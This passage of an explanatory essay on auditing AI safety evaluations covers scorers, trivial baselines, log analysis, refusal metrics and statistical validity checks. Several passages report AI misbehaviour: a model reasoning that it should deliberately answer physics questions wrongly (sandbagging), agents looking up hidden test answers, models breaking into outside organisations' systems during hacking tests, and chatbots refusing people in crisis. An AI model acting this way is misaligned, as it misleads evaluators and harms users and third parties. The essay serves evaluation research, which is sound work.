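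It also helps to write down which result would change the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic model, thezvi complains that the biology scores rose without reaching the next threshold, and asks how high they would have had to go. If nobody can answer that, it is hard to say what claim the items support. A claim that new safety training made a model safer requires a comparison with the same model before the training. Business Standard reports that Anthropic wants developers to keep such causal tests separate from tests that only observe how a model behaves.

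On the fraud pathway, the refusal item tests a precondition of winning the widow's trust, but a competent fraudster wouldn't announce his plan. Business Standard reports Anthropic's example of a user who says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and whose questions gradually reveal that he is looking for vulnerable people. Our item doesn't test that approach, so passing it shows only that the model won't help fraudsters who state their plans.

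The agent task involves a different kind of fraud, in which a customer cheats a company. The customer makes a false or unjustified demand, the agent gives in, the company pays, and nobody recovers the money. The item reproduces the second step, the agent giving in, with a simulated customer.

### Passing without the attribute and failing with it

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist, discussing the Claude 4 system card, asked whether Anthropic would have observed the same results if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. The same question can be asked of any test item. If a model without the attribute being tested would probably have passed too, the pass is weak evidence of that attribute.

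| | How a model could pass without the attribute | How a model could fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal item | It refuses anything about widows and money, or it recognises the prompt from its training data | It declines but explains how such scams work, and the judge counts the explanation as help |
| Agent task | It crashes before touching the booking | It finds a solution that the policy permits but the answer key doesn't |

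Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while being tested on τ2-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. The scorer recorded a failure, though Anthropic thought the model had found a better solution for the customer.

A refusal can also come from a filter outside the model. Whether this matters depends on the claim the test is used to support. A filter protects the public from fraudsters who use the company's own service, but its refusals don't show what the model would do if someone stole its weights.

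### The answer key and the scorer

Anthropic suggests that, for each task, two experts working separately should agree on whether an answer passes. Our refusal item would probably fail this check as written. One fraud specialist might accept a refusal that came with a general warning about scams, while another might think the warning told the user too much. The designer has to decide such cases in advance and include the decisions in the judge's instructions.

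An agent task needs a reference solution, a known good answer that the auditor runs through the scorer. If the reference fails, the task is broken. The instructions should also make clear everything the scorer checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, found tests that checked for a script in a particular location that the instructions hadn't specified.

Anthropic advises treating repeated failure by a leading model, such as no correct answers in 100 attempts, as a likely sign that the task is broken. This advice is harder to rely on in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer who wants to show that its model is harmless has little reason to investigate a score of zero. A working reference solution shows that the task can be solved, whether or not the developer investigates.

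The scorer can greatly affect the total score. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the scorer had rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and couldn't be reproduced exactly. After the fixes, and with less restrictive supporting software, the model scored 95%. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) put the underestimate from over-strict grading at 17%, so much of the increase probably came from the other changes.

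When a language model scores answers, the auditor has to check its judgments against people's. Business Standard lists several faults in model judges that Anthropic has warned about, including giving long answers higher scores and rating an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Kirgis and colleagues advise checking the judge on a balanced sample of cases not used to write its instructions.

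A balanced sample can mislead, however, if harmful answers are rare. Suppose a fraud specialist picks out 100 harmful answers and 100 harmless ones, and the judge flags 90 of the harmful answers and 5 of the harmless ones. It is right 92.5% of the time. In a full run of 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful. The judge will flag about 18 of those and 49 of the other 980, so it will report a harm rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. The auditor can correct for this:

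true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.02. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the full run as in the sample.

### Trivial baselines

A program that always prints "I can't help with that" would pass our refusal item and every other item like it. Adding harmless requests to the test, as SecureBio does, would catch it. For our item, a harmless request might come from a bank that wants a leaflet about romance scams. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) takes this approach in a new safety index, which is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

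The choice of mean matters more than it may seem. With invented weights of two to one, an ordinary average would give the always-refusing program (2 × 100 + 0) / 3, or 67 points. A model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones would get only 65, although it can tell them apart to some extent and the program can't. A harmonic mean, which falls to zero if either part is zero, would give the program nothing. An auditor can find out how a formula treats blanket refusal by entering those scores. (The equivalent baseline for R-Judge, in which models have to spot dangerous conduct by agents, is a program that labels everything unsafe.)

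The simplest baseline for an agent benchmark is an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Many of the tasks, like ours, should end with the database unchanged.

Evaluators often report τ-Bench results as pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five of five attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt has only a 24% chance of doing so. Kirgis and colleagues found that 13 leading models averaged 20.8% on this measure. An agent that does nothing behaves identically every time, so on the same version of the tasks its pass^5 should match its single-attempt success rate of about 38%, well above the models' average.

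The designer could repair our task by requiring the agent to tell the customer clearly that no refund is due. The designer could also add a matching task in which the policy allows a refund and the agent has to pay it, so an agent that did nothing would fail both tasks.

Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main parts are for checking that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested, and that the recorded result shows that the agent completed the task. A further part covers what designers should tell readers about known flaws in a benchmark. When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack real flaws in web applications, they reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33%.

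### Reading the logs

The log of an agent's run includes its instructions, every action and response, and the final answer with its grade. A log of our refusal item is short, but it should show whether the model or a filter refused and what else the model wrote. A log of the agent task would show whether the agent looked up the policy and kept to it or promised a refund and then failed to issue it, two cases that leave the same booking record.

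Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of what people have found in test logs. In some tests of hacking skill, agents looked up the hidden strings in blog posts, so their scores overstated their skill. In other tests, models declined the task or stopped without explanation, and the scorer counted this as failure. In tests of dangerous capabilities, this mistakes unwillingness for inability. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

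An auditor has to decide beforehand what to look for. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if the concern is a rare, disastrous action such as deleting a database, a few confirmed cases may be enough. The search should then miss as few cases as possible, because people can check the false alarms by hand. Measuring how a behaviour affects success is harder, and both missed cases and false alarms can distort the result. The auditor should start by counting how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. If an agent searches for leaked answers in 30 runs and fails 28 of them, the searching has hardly inflated its score, though the cheating might still worry an evaluator.

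In 13 τ-Bench Airline tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the airline's policy forbade. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, a difference an airline would miss if it looked only at the scores.

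One reasonable objection to relying on logs is that agents often find valid methods the designer didn't expect. For this reason, Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depended on a lucky shortcut may not recur. These positions are compatible if the scorer grades the outcome and the auditor reads the path. The amount of reading is a harder problem. Some runs take thousands of steps, so evaluators use language models to read them, and somebody has to check those models.

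Reading a sample by hand gives only limited assurance. If an auditor reads 50 randomly chosen passes and finds no cheating, the true rate could still be almost 6%, because at a 6% rate a sample of 50 would contain no cheating about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). Audits can also find problems unrelated to the score. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company went back over the transcripts of its hacking tests in July 2026 and found three cases in which a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations.

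### Having an expert attempt the item

For the agent task, the auditor could give an experienced airline employee the same policy, database and customer that the agent gets. If the employee can't tell whether a refund is due, the policy is too vague for the item to be fair. If two employees reach different answers, the item partly measures whether the agent agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

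A fraud investigator can do something similar with the refusal item by writing the best response they can. They might refuse, mention that the plan is a crime and stop there, or they might ask a few questions about the user's debts because they think that would do more to prevent the fraud. They can also judge whether the requested messages would help a fraudster at all, since refusing to write messages that anyone could write in ten minutes prevents very little.

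An expert's failure is less informative when the task is extremely hard. Few mathematicians could solve most of the problems in a test built to challenge the best AI models. Experts can still check a worked solution, which takes much less skill and time than finding one.

### What audits have found

Auditors have found errors in a large share of the items in several well-known capability tests.

| Test | Items behind the figure | Share with errors |
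|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 138 of the 500 problems | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (a harder successor) | The whole set, by estimate | About 30% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | The whole set | 42% |
| τ-Bench Airline (customer service) | All 50 tasks | 50% |

OpenAI published the first two figures in February and July 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath problems in June, and Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline. The three groups defined errors differently, so the percentages can't be used to rank the tests by quality.

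The share of faulty items an audit finds also depends on which items it checks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, where faulty tests were most likely to turn up. At least 82 of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 are 16.4% of the full set of 500, and the proportion of faulty problems could be much lower among the other 362 than among the 138.

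Kirgis and colleagues also began with failures, looking for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then had language models examine the logs and checked each task themselves. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

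If the 50 tasks counted equally, the faulty half averaged only 1.6%, since (40.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 20.8. The score rose from 20.8% to 40.0% because the auditors removed tasks that almost no model passed consistently. Removing a task that has no valid solution is right, but removing any set of very hard tasks would have had the same effect, so the check by hand is important. An auditor who examines only failures will also miss errors that let models pass too easily, such as those the do-nothing agent exposed.

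Developers use software engineering and mathematics tests in judging catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute reported that one developer used hard SWE-bench Verified problems to test whether a model could do AI research on its own. A broken scorer could then give false reassurance. Suppose a developer treats any score below 60% as evidence of inability, and a model can solve 70% of the problems. If a fifth of the scorers reject every correct solution, the model would score 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and appear safe.

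A high score on a refusal test is reassuring, so errors that let models pass too easily are more dangerous than errors that make them fail. Auditors should probably look first at passes in tests of good behaviour and at failures in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring.

Flawed test items can make scores hard to interpret even when the scoring code works correctly. In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues examined four datasets for detecting stereotypes in language models. The datasets contained pairs of sentences, and a model that preferred the stereotypical sentence in each pair would count as biased. The researchers found pairs that expressed no meaningful stereotype, compared groups that weren't comparable, or differed in grammar as well as content.

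### Refusal rate as an easy proxy

Test designers often measure refusal because it is fairly easy to recognise. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, ranked models by how many harmful responses they gave to 1,000 prompts, so our program that refuses everything would have come first.

Suicide is the clearest case in which refusal rates are a poor measure of safety. Suppose 100 people in crisis write to each of two chatbots. The first refuses to discuss suicide with any of them. The second talks to all of them, guides 95 towards human help and says something harmful to five. A test that rewards refusals would favour the first chatbot, which refused everyone. A test that counts harmful answers would also favour it, because it gave none and the second gave five. Only a test that counts appropriate responses would show that the first chatbot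 helped nobody and the second helped 95 people.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The evaluation assesses whether the model responded appropriately to a given input. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company now calls declining to engage with a user in crisis a failure in itself. The company also says that a flat refusal is rarely appropriate in biology and cybersecurity, where it wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would make harm easier.

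An appropriate response has several parts, and a chatbot may manage only some of them. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct users to sources of help. A single score could easily hide that failure. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests grading each part separately as a pass or a fail, with clinicians helping to decide borderline cases.

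Anthropic has used a test of this broader kind on its own models, sending single messages about suicide or self-harm that were clearly dangerous, harmless or ambiguous. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to the clearly dangerous messages 98.6% of the time and Haiku 4.5 99.3%. Its guidance recommends at least 1,000 items for a test of single messages. With 1,000 independent items for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.46 percentage points, so the gap of 0.7 points could well be chance.

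Refusal rates can also exaggerate danger, because a model may agree to a harmful request and then write something useless. Souly and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Researchers had reported high success rates for many jailbreaks, often because their scorers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal. Souly and colleagues wrote 313 forbidden requests and had a language model judge how specific and how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5:

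score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that complies but gets 1 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.125, whereas a simple count of non-refusals would record a complete success. With this scorer, many of the jailbreaks were much less effective than researchers had reported. Some of them also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, which helps explain the poor answers. The models are now old, so the individual results matter less than the method.

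Judging a whole conversation instead of one reply makes the test more realistic, but it also changes what the failure rate measures. Anthropic fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. If a model has an independent 2% chance of a bad response at each turn, it will fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A developer that moved from single messages to long conversations would report a much higher failure rate for an unchanged model, so comparing the two rates would be misleading.

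Measuring refusal still makes sense when a request has no legitimate purpose. Artificial Analysis restricts its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. However, the index appears to cover self-harm. A model is right to refuse to describe a method of self-harm, but a score based on refusal is the same whether the model then offers support or ends the conversation.

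### What a sound item can still miss

A test item may need another audit when the models change. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and made-up data, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. For example, our simulated airline customer might convince this year's agent but not its successor.

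Checking items one at a time also can't reveal what is missing from a test suite. A set of 500 excellent refusal prompts about fraud would pass every step of the procedure without including any long conversations. Statistical models of item responses can help find odd items in a large set, but they also analyze only existing items.

Most importantly, an item can have no technical flaws and still have no link to harm. Suppose that, for the earlier question about the legal definition of fraud, two lawyers agree on the answer, the scorer accepts every correct wording, random guessing fails, and the logs show that models reach the answer through sound legal reasoning. Only the second step of the audit would rule out using the question to judge whether the model helps fraudsters. That judgment requires evidence about what fraudsters need, which checking the item itself cannot provide.

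## Statistical tests of what scores have in common

Checking a test item by hand can show that it works as intended, but not whether it measures the same thing as other tests with the same name. To find out, researchers give many models several tests and check which scores rise and fall together.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that two tests of the same attribute should agree (*convergent validity*) and that tests of different attributes should agree less (*discriminant validity*). Suppose an evaluator has two tests of whether models refuse to help fraudsters, one using single messages and the other long conversations. If their scores correlate at 0.7 across models, and each correlates at only 0.2 with scores on a chemistry exam, both tests may well reflect a reluctance to help fraudsters. If all three sets of scores correlate with one another at 0.7,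 the fraud tests may reflect only each model's general ability.

Campbell and Fiske also warned that tests can agree because they share a method. If the same AI judge grades both fraud tests, its quirks could produce some of the agreement. Agreement between tests that use different methods is more convincing.

### Rank correlation and partial correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, depends only on how two tests order the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *n* is the number of models and there are no ties, then:

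ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For example, five models might rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one test and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another. Four of them move by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. ρ is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed.

A *partial correlation* estimates how far two scores would still agree among models that were equal on some third measure. For scores *x* and *y* and a third measure *z*, the usual formula is:

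partial correlation = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 × *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²))

If two refusal tests correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with general ability, their partial correlation after controlling for ability is (0.6 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.22. Ability would then account for most of the agreement between the tests. A poor measure of ability will usually remove only part of ability's influence from the result.

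### Safety benchmarks that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used rank correlation to find out how many safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. They first needed one number for each model's ability, so they collected its scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. They then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. If **B** is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and **w** is the list of weights, then:

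capability scores = **Bw**

For 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores on the 12 benchmarks. The number was 4.58 for Llama-3 70B Instruct and −7.56 for the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat.

Ren and colleagues then correlated the capability scores with safety scores, turning the latter round where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
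|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
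| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the top four safety benchmarks were at least as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary capability benchmark. A developer could raise its score on any of those four by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, whether or not it is intentional.

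The scoring method alone can make a test of calibration mostly measure accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Another is always 99% confident but right only 90% of the time. It is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.098. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores closely tracked accuracy across language models, with a correlation of 0.955. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

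The paper describes the correlations of MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy with capability as low, but the figure for Sycophancy is −0.67, which is low only in the sense that it is negative. The sycophancy score predicts general ability slightly better than Chatbot Arena, a ranking by users' votes that correlated with capability at 0.62. Because more capable models tend to score worse on sycophancy, a developer couldn't pass off a larger model as a less sycophantic one, but the test still isn't independent of ability.

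A high correlation with general ability also doesn't make a test wrong. More capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits anyone who wants accurate answers, whatever the cause. The correlation matters when a developer claims that its safety work improved the score, because readers can't tell from the score whether the improvement came from that work or from a bigger model. Some correlation with general ability is expected in tests of dangerous skills.

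A low correlation is even less informative, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that low correlations don't show that a benchmark is good. They also found it hard to predict from a benchmark's description whether its scores would correlate with capability, and they recommend that designers measure and report the correlation. The figures come from models that are now more than two years old.

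### Whether general ability is one thing

Adjusting for general ability makes sense only if the ability score itself means something. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such scores often stand in for model size. The thesis uses *factor analysis*, which explains a model's many test scores by a few hidden attributes:

**x** = **Lf** + **e**

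Here **x** is the list of a model's scores, **f** is its levels of the hidden attributes, **L** is how strongly each score depends on each attribute, and **e** is the part of each score that no shared attribute explains. Principal component analysis has no equivalent of **e**, so errors caused by one test's confusing instructions can end up in the ability score.

Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters in each model. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and tended to be higher in larger models. When Kearns added model size to the analysis and let scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, the largest factor accounted for only 41%.

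Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size, but the results give at least as much evidence for an effect of the S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but without model size also had a largest factor of 41%, followed by factors of 37% and 14%. The number of abilities a researcher finds can therefore depend on an assumption about how ability turns into scores.

The new method also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis slightly better than an existing method, but the average improvement could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.64). Kearns doesn't claim that the factors cause the scores, and the tasks included no safety tests.

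### Agent-safety tests that rank models differently

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined in *Safety, or Just Capability?* whether it matters which single safety score a company uses to choose a model to act as an agent. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the model acts as an agent and encounters planted instructions. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the main comparisons concern the other three benchmarks.

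One problem was visible before any comparison. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines *precision*, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with *recall*, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a proportion π of records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 score is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results.

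| | Unsafe records caught | Harmless records cleared | Average of the two | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always answers "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 100% | 4% | 0.52 | About 0.70 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | About 55% | 97% | 0.76 | 0.702 |

(The approximate figures are calculated from others that Wang and colleagues report.) Llama 3.1 8B flags nearly every record as unsafe, while o3-mini rarely flags safe records but misses almost half of the unsafe ones. Their F1 scores are nearly the same, but they differ clearly in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of unsafe records correctly flagged and the percentage of safe records correctly passed.

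The choice of metric also affects whether R-Judge seems to measure general ability. Across 20 models, F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated with MMLU at only 0.16.

The three main benchmarks rank the same 18 models quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but it recognized the fewest harmless records as safe on R-Judge and was second from bottom on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited ability, because the scoring treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Its InjecAgent result is also uncertain, because only 116 of its 300 answers were usable. It resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those, but the figure could be anywhere from 12% to 74% depending on how the unusable answers are counted.

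The disagreement doesn't seem to come from having too few items, because when Wang and colleagues split a benchmark's items in half at random, the two halves produced almost identical rankings of the models. They don't regard the disagreement as a fault in any one benchmark, since spotting danger in someone else's actions is a different task from resisting a trick. The mistake would be to use one score as a substitute for another. They cite earlier work by Li and colleagues (2026), who catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and also found low agreement among the four they compared on 12 models.

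### How a handful of models can mislead

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and refusing or failing harmful tasks on AgentHarm. At an early stage, when only seven models had results on both, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off.

Chance alone could have produced the first result. If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated, ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is about 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation across all 18 models is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer's models at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

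A developer often trains several models on similar data with similar methods, so the models aren't independent, and five from one company may provide little more evidence than one or two. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated ranges by resampling whole developers instead of individual models.

They then compared the benchmarks with three outside measures, after adjusting for knowledge. Their measure of knowledge combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They converted all the scores to ranks, removed the part that knowledge predicted, and correlated what was left.

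| | Success at customer-service tasks | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, unadjusted | +0.60 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records cleared | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.72 |

More knowledgeable models did better at customer service, and adding safety scores did not detectably improve predictions of their performance. Safety scores could still be related to skill at such tasks. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance or better of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or higher, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

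Knowledge was almost uncorrelated with resistance to jailbreaks in this group of models. In a larger group of 41 models, the correlation was +0.34. Both correlations are far below those for ETHICS or TruthfulQA, so the pattern that Ren and colleagues found for tests of moral knowledge and accuracy doesn't extend to every safety test.

The +0.72 for AgentHarm, based on 19 models, is the study's strongest sign of convergent validity. The jailbreak measure applied three published jailbreaks to requests from StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues designed to catch empty answers. AgentHarm involves tools and many steps, so the agreement isn't simply due to an identical format. But both tests count compliance with harmful requests, and OpenAI models grade both. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that the tests share an attribute, not that either measures safety in general.

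The size of the correlation is also uncertain. Resampling developers gave a range from +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no AgentHarm score, and if both had scored very high, the range would have included zero. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

### Whether one score reflects one attribute

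Correlating total scores can't show whether the items within a test measure the same thing. Stewart and colleagues examined this for refusal with four datasets from HELM Safety that all seem to test whether models decline harmful requests. Three of them, AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, were saturated, with mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 across 81 models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a mean pass rate of 0.67, which left enough variation to study.

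*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimate the properties of items and test-takers together. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's level of the attribute. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the level at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply that chance changes around that level.

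| Discrimination | Chance for a model one unit below *b* | Chance for a model one unit above *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

An auditor can use these estimates to find items worth reading. Results on an item with discrimination near zero hardly depend on what the other items measure. If the discrimination is negative, models with more of the attribute fail more often, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. An item can also be too easy to help compare current models. With a discrimination of 1, a model four units above the item's difficulty passes 98% of the time.

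A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing, originally to allow for guessing on multiple-choice exams. Versions with several attributes replace *a*(θ − *b*) with a sum, so strength in one attribute can make up for weakness in another.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether one attribute was enough for HarmBench by fitting several versions to 80% of the recorded passes and failures on 398 items and predicting the other 20%. They measured the errors by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a version gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss means better predictions. The last column shows each log-loss converted back into a typical probability, e^(−log-loss).

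| Version | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One attribute, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three attributes, for direct requests, requests within a longer text, and copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven attributes, one for each topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-attribute version beat the best one-attribute version in all five random splits of the data. The HarmBench score therefore doesn't reflect a single tendency to refuse, which supports Yu and colleagues' complaint that the score mixes very different kinds of harm.

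Copyright items were the least like the others. Models' levels on direct requests and requests within a longer text correlated at 0.785, but their levels on copyright correlated with those two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorised them. A model that has never seen the lyrics will pass even if it doesn't refuse the request.

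The evidence that the remaining items measure more than one thing is weaker. Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from those within a longer text reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A better one-attribute model might have done as well. The one used was the two-parameter version, which on the full data had fitted worse than a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination, even on the answers used for fitting. The simpler version is a special case of the two-parameter one, so this shouldn't happen if the software finds the best fit.

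The total score still has some value. Predicting every answer from the overall 67% pass rate alone gives a log-loss of about 0.63. The best one-attribute version halves that, partly by using the difficulty of each item, and adding more attributes improves it by less. The results don't establish how many attributes there are, since three and seven predict about equally well. They also depend on HELM's two AI judges and on counting only perfect marks as passes.

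### Items that treat developers differently

If an item measures only refusal, two models with the same tendency to refuse should have the same chance of passing it, whoever made them. Psychologists call a difference in those chances *differential item functioning*. For example, a question about cricket scores in a mathematics exam might be harder for pupils who don't know the game, even if they are as good at arithmetic as those who do.

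The standard check, the Mantel-Haenszel test, sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares groups within each band.

| Ability band | Developer A: pass, fail | Developer B: pass, fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Higher | 9, 1 | 7, 3 |

For each band, the calculation multiplies A's passes by B's failures and divides by the number of models in the band. Summing over the bands gives 4 × 8/20 + 9 × 3/20 = 2.95. The same calculation with A's failures and B's passes gives 6 × 2/20 + 1 × 7/20 = 0.95. The ratio of the two sums is 3.1, so the odds of passing are about three times as high for A's models as for equally able models from B. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. With so few models, chance often produces ratios well away from 1, so Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of results with no group differences to decide how large a ratio had to be to flag an item.

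One study compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. When it matched the models on a single refusal level, 13 items behaved differently for the two developers. When it instead matched them separately for direct requests, requests within a longer text, and copyright, only one of those items still behaved differently.

The single score may have caused most of the apparent differences by mixing several behaviours. But matching can also hide a real difference. Suppose one company trains its models especially hard to refuse copyright requests. Its models will do better on the copyright items than their overall scores predict. If the evaluator matches models on their copyright scores instead, this gap disappears, although the companies' models still behave differently. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule this out.

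The check doesn't show which group is safer either. Models available only through a company's service passed 77.6% of HarmBench items on average, compared with 50.7% for models with openly available weights. The check flagged no items between these groups because the difference was spread across the test.

### Short bias tests and realistic use

Tests of social bias looked fairly good by the standard in *Safetywashing*, because several had low correlations with general ability. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs was 0.29. Yet CrowS-Pairs was one of four datasets of paired sentences in which Blodgett and colleagues had found meaningless stereotypes and mismatched groups. Its scores didn't just reflect general ability, but the low correlation didn't show what else they reflected.

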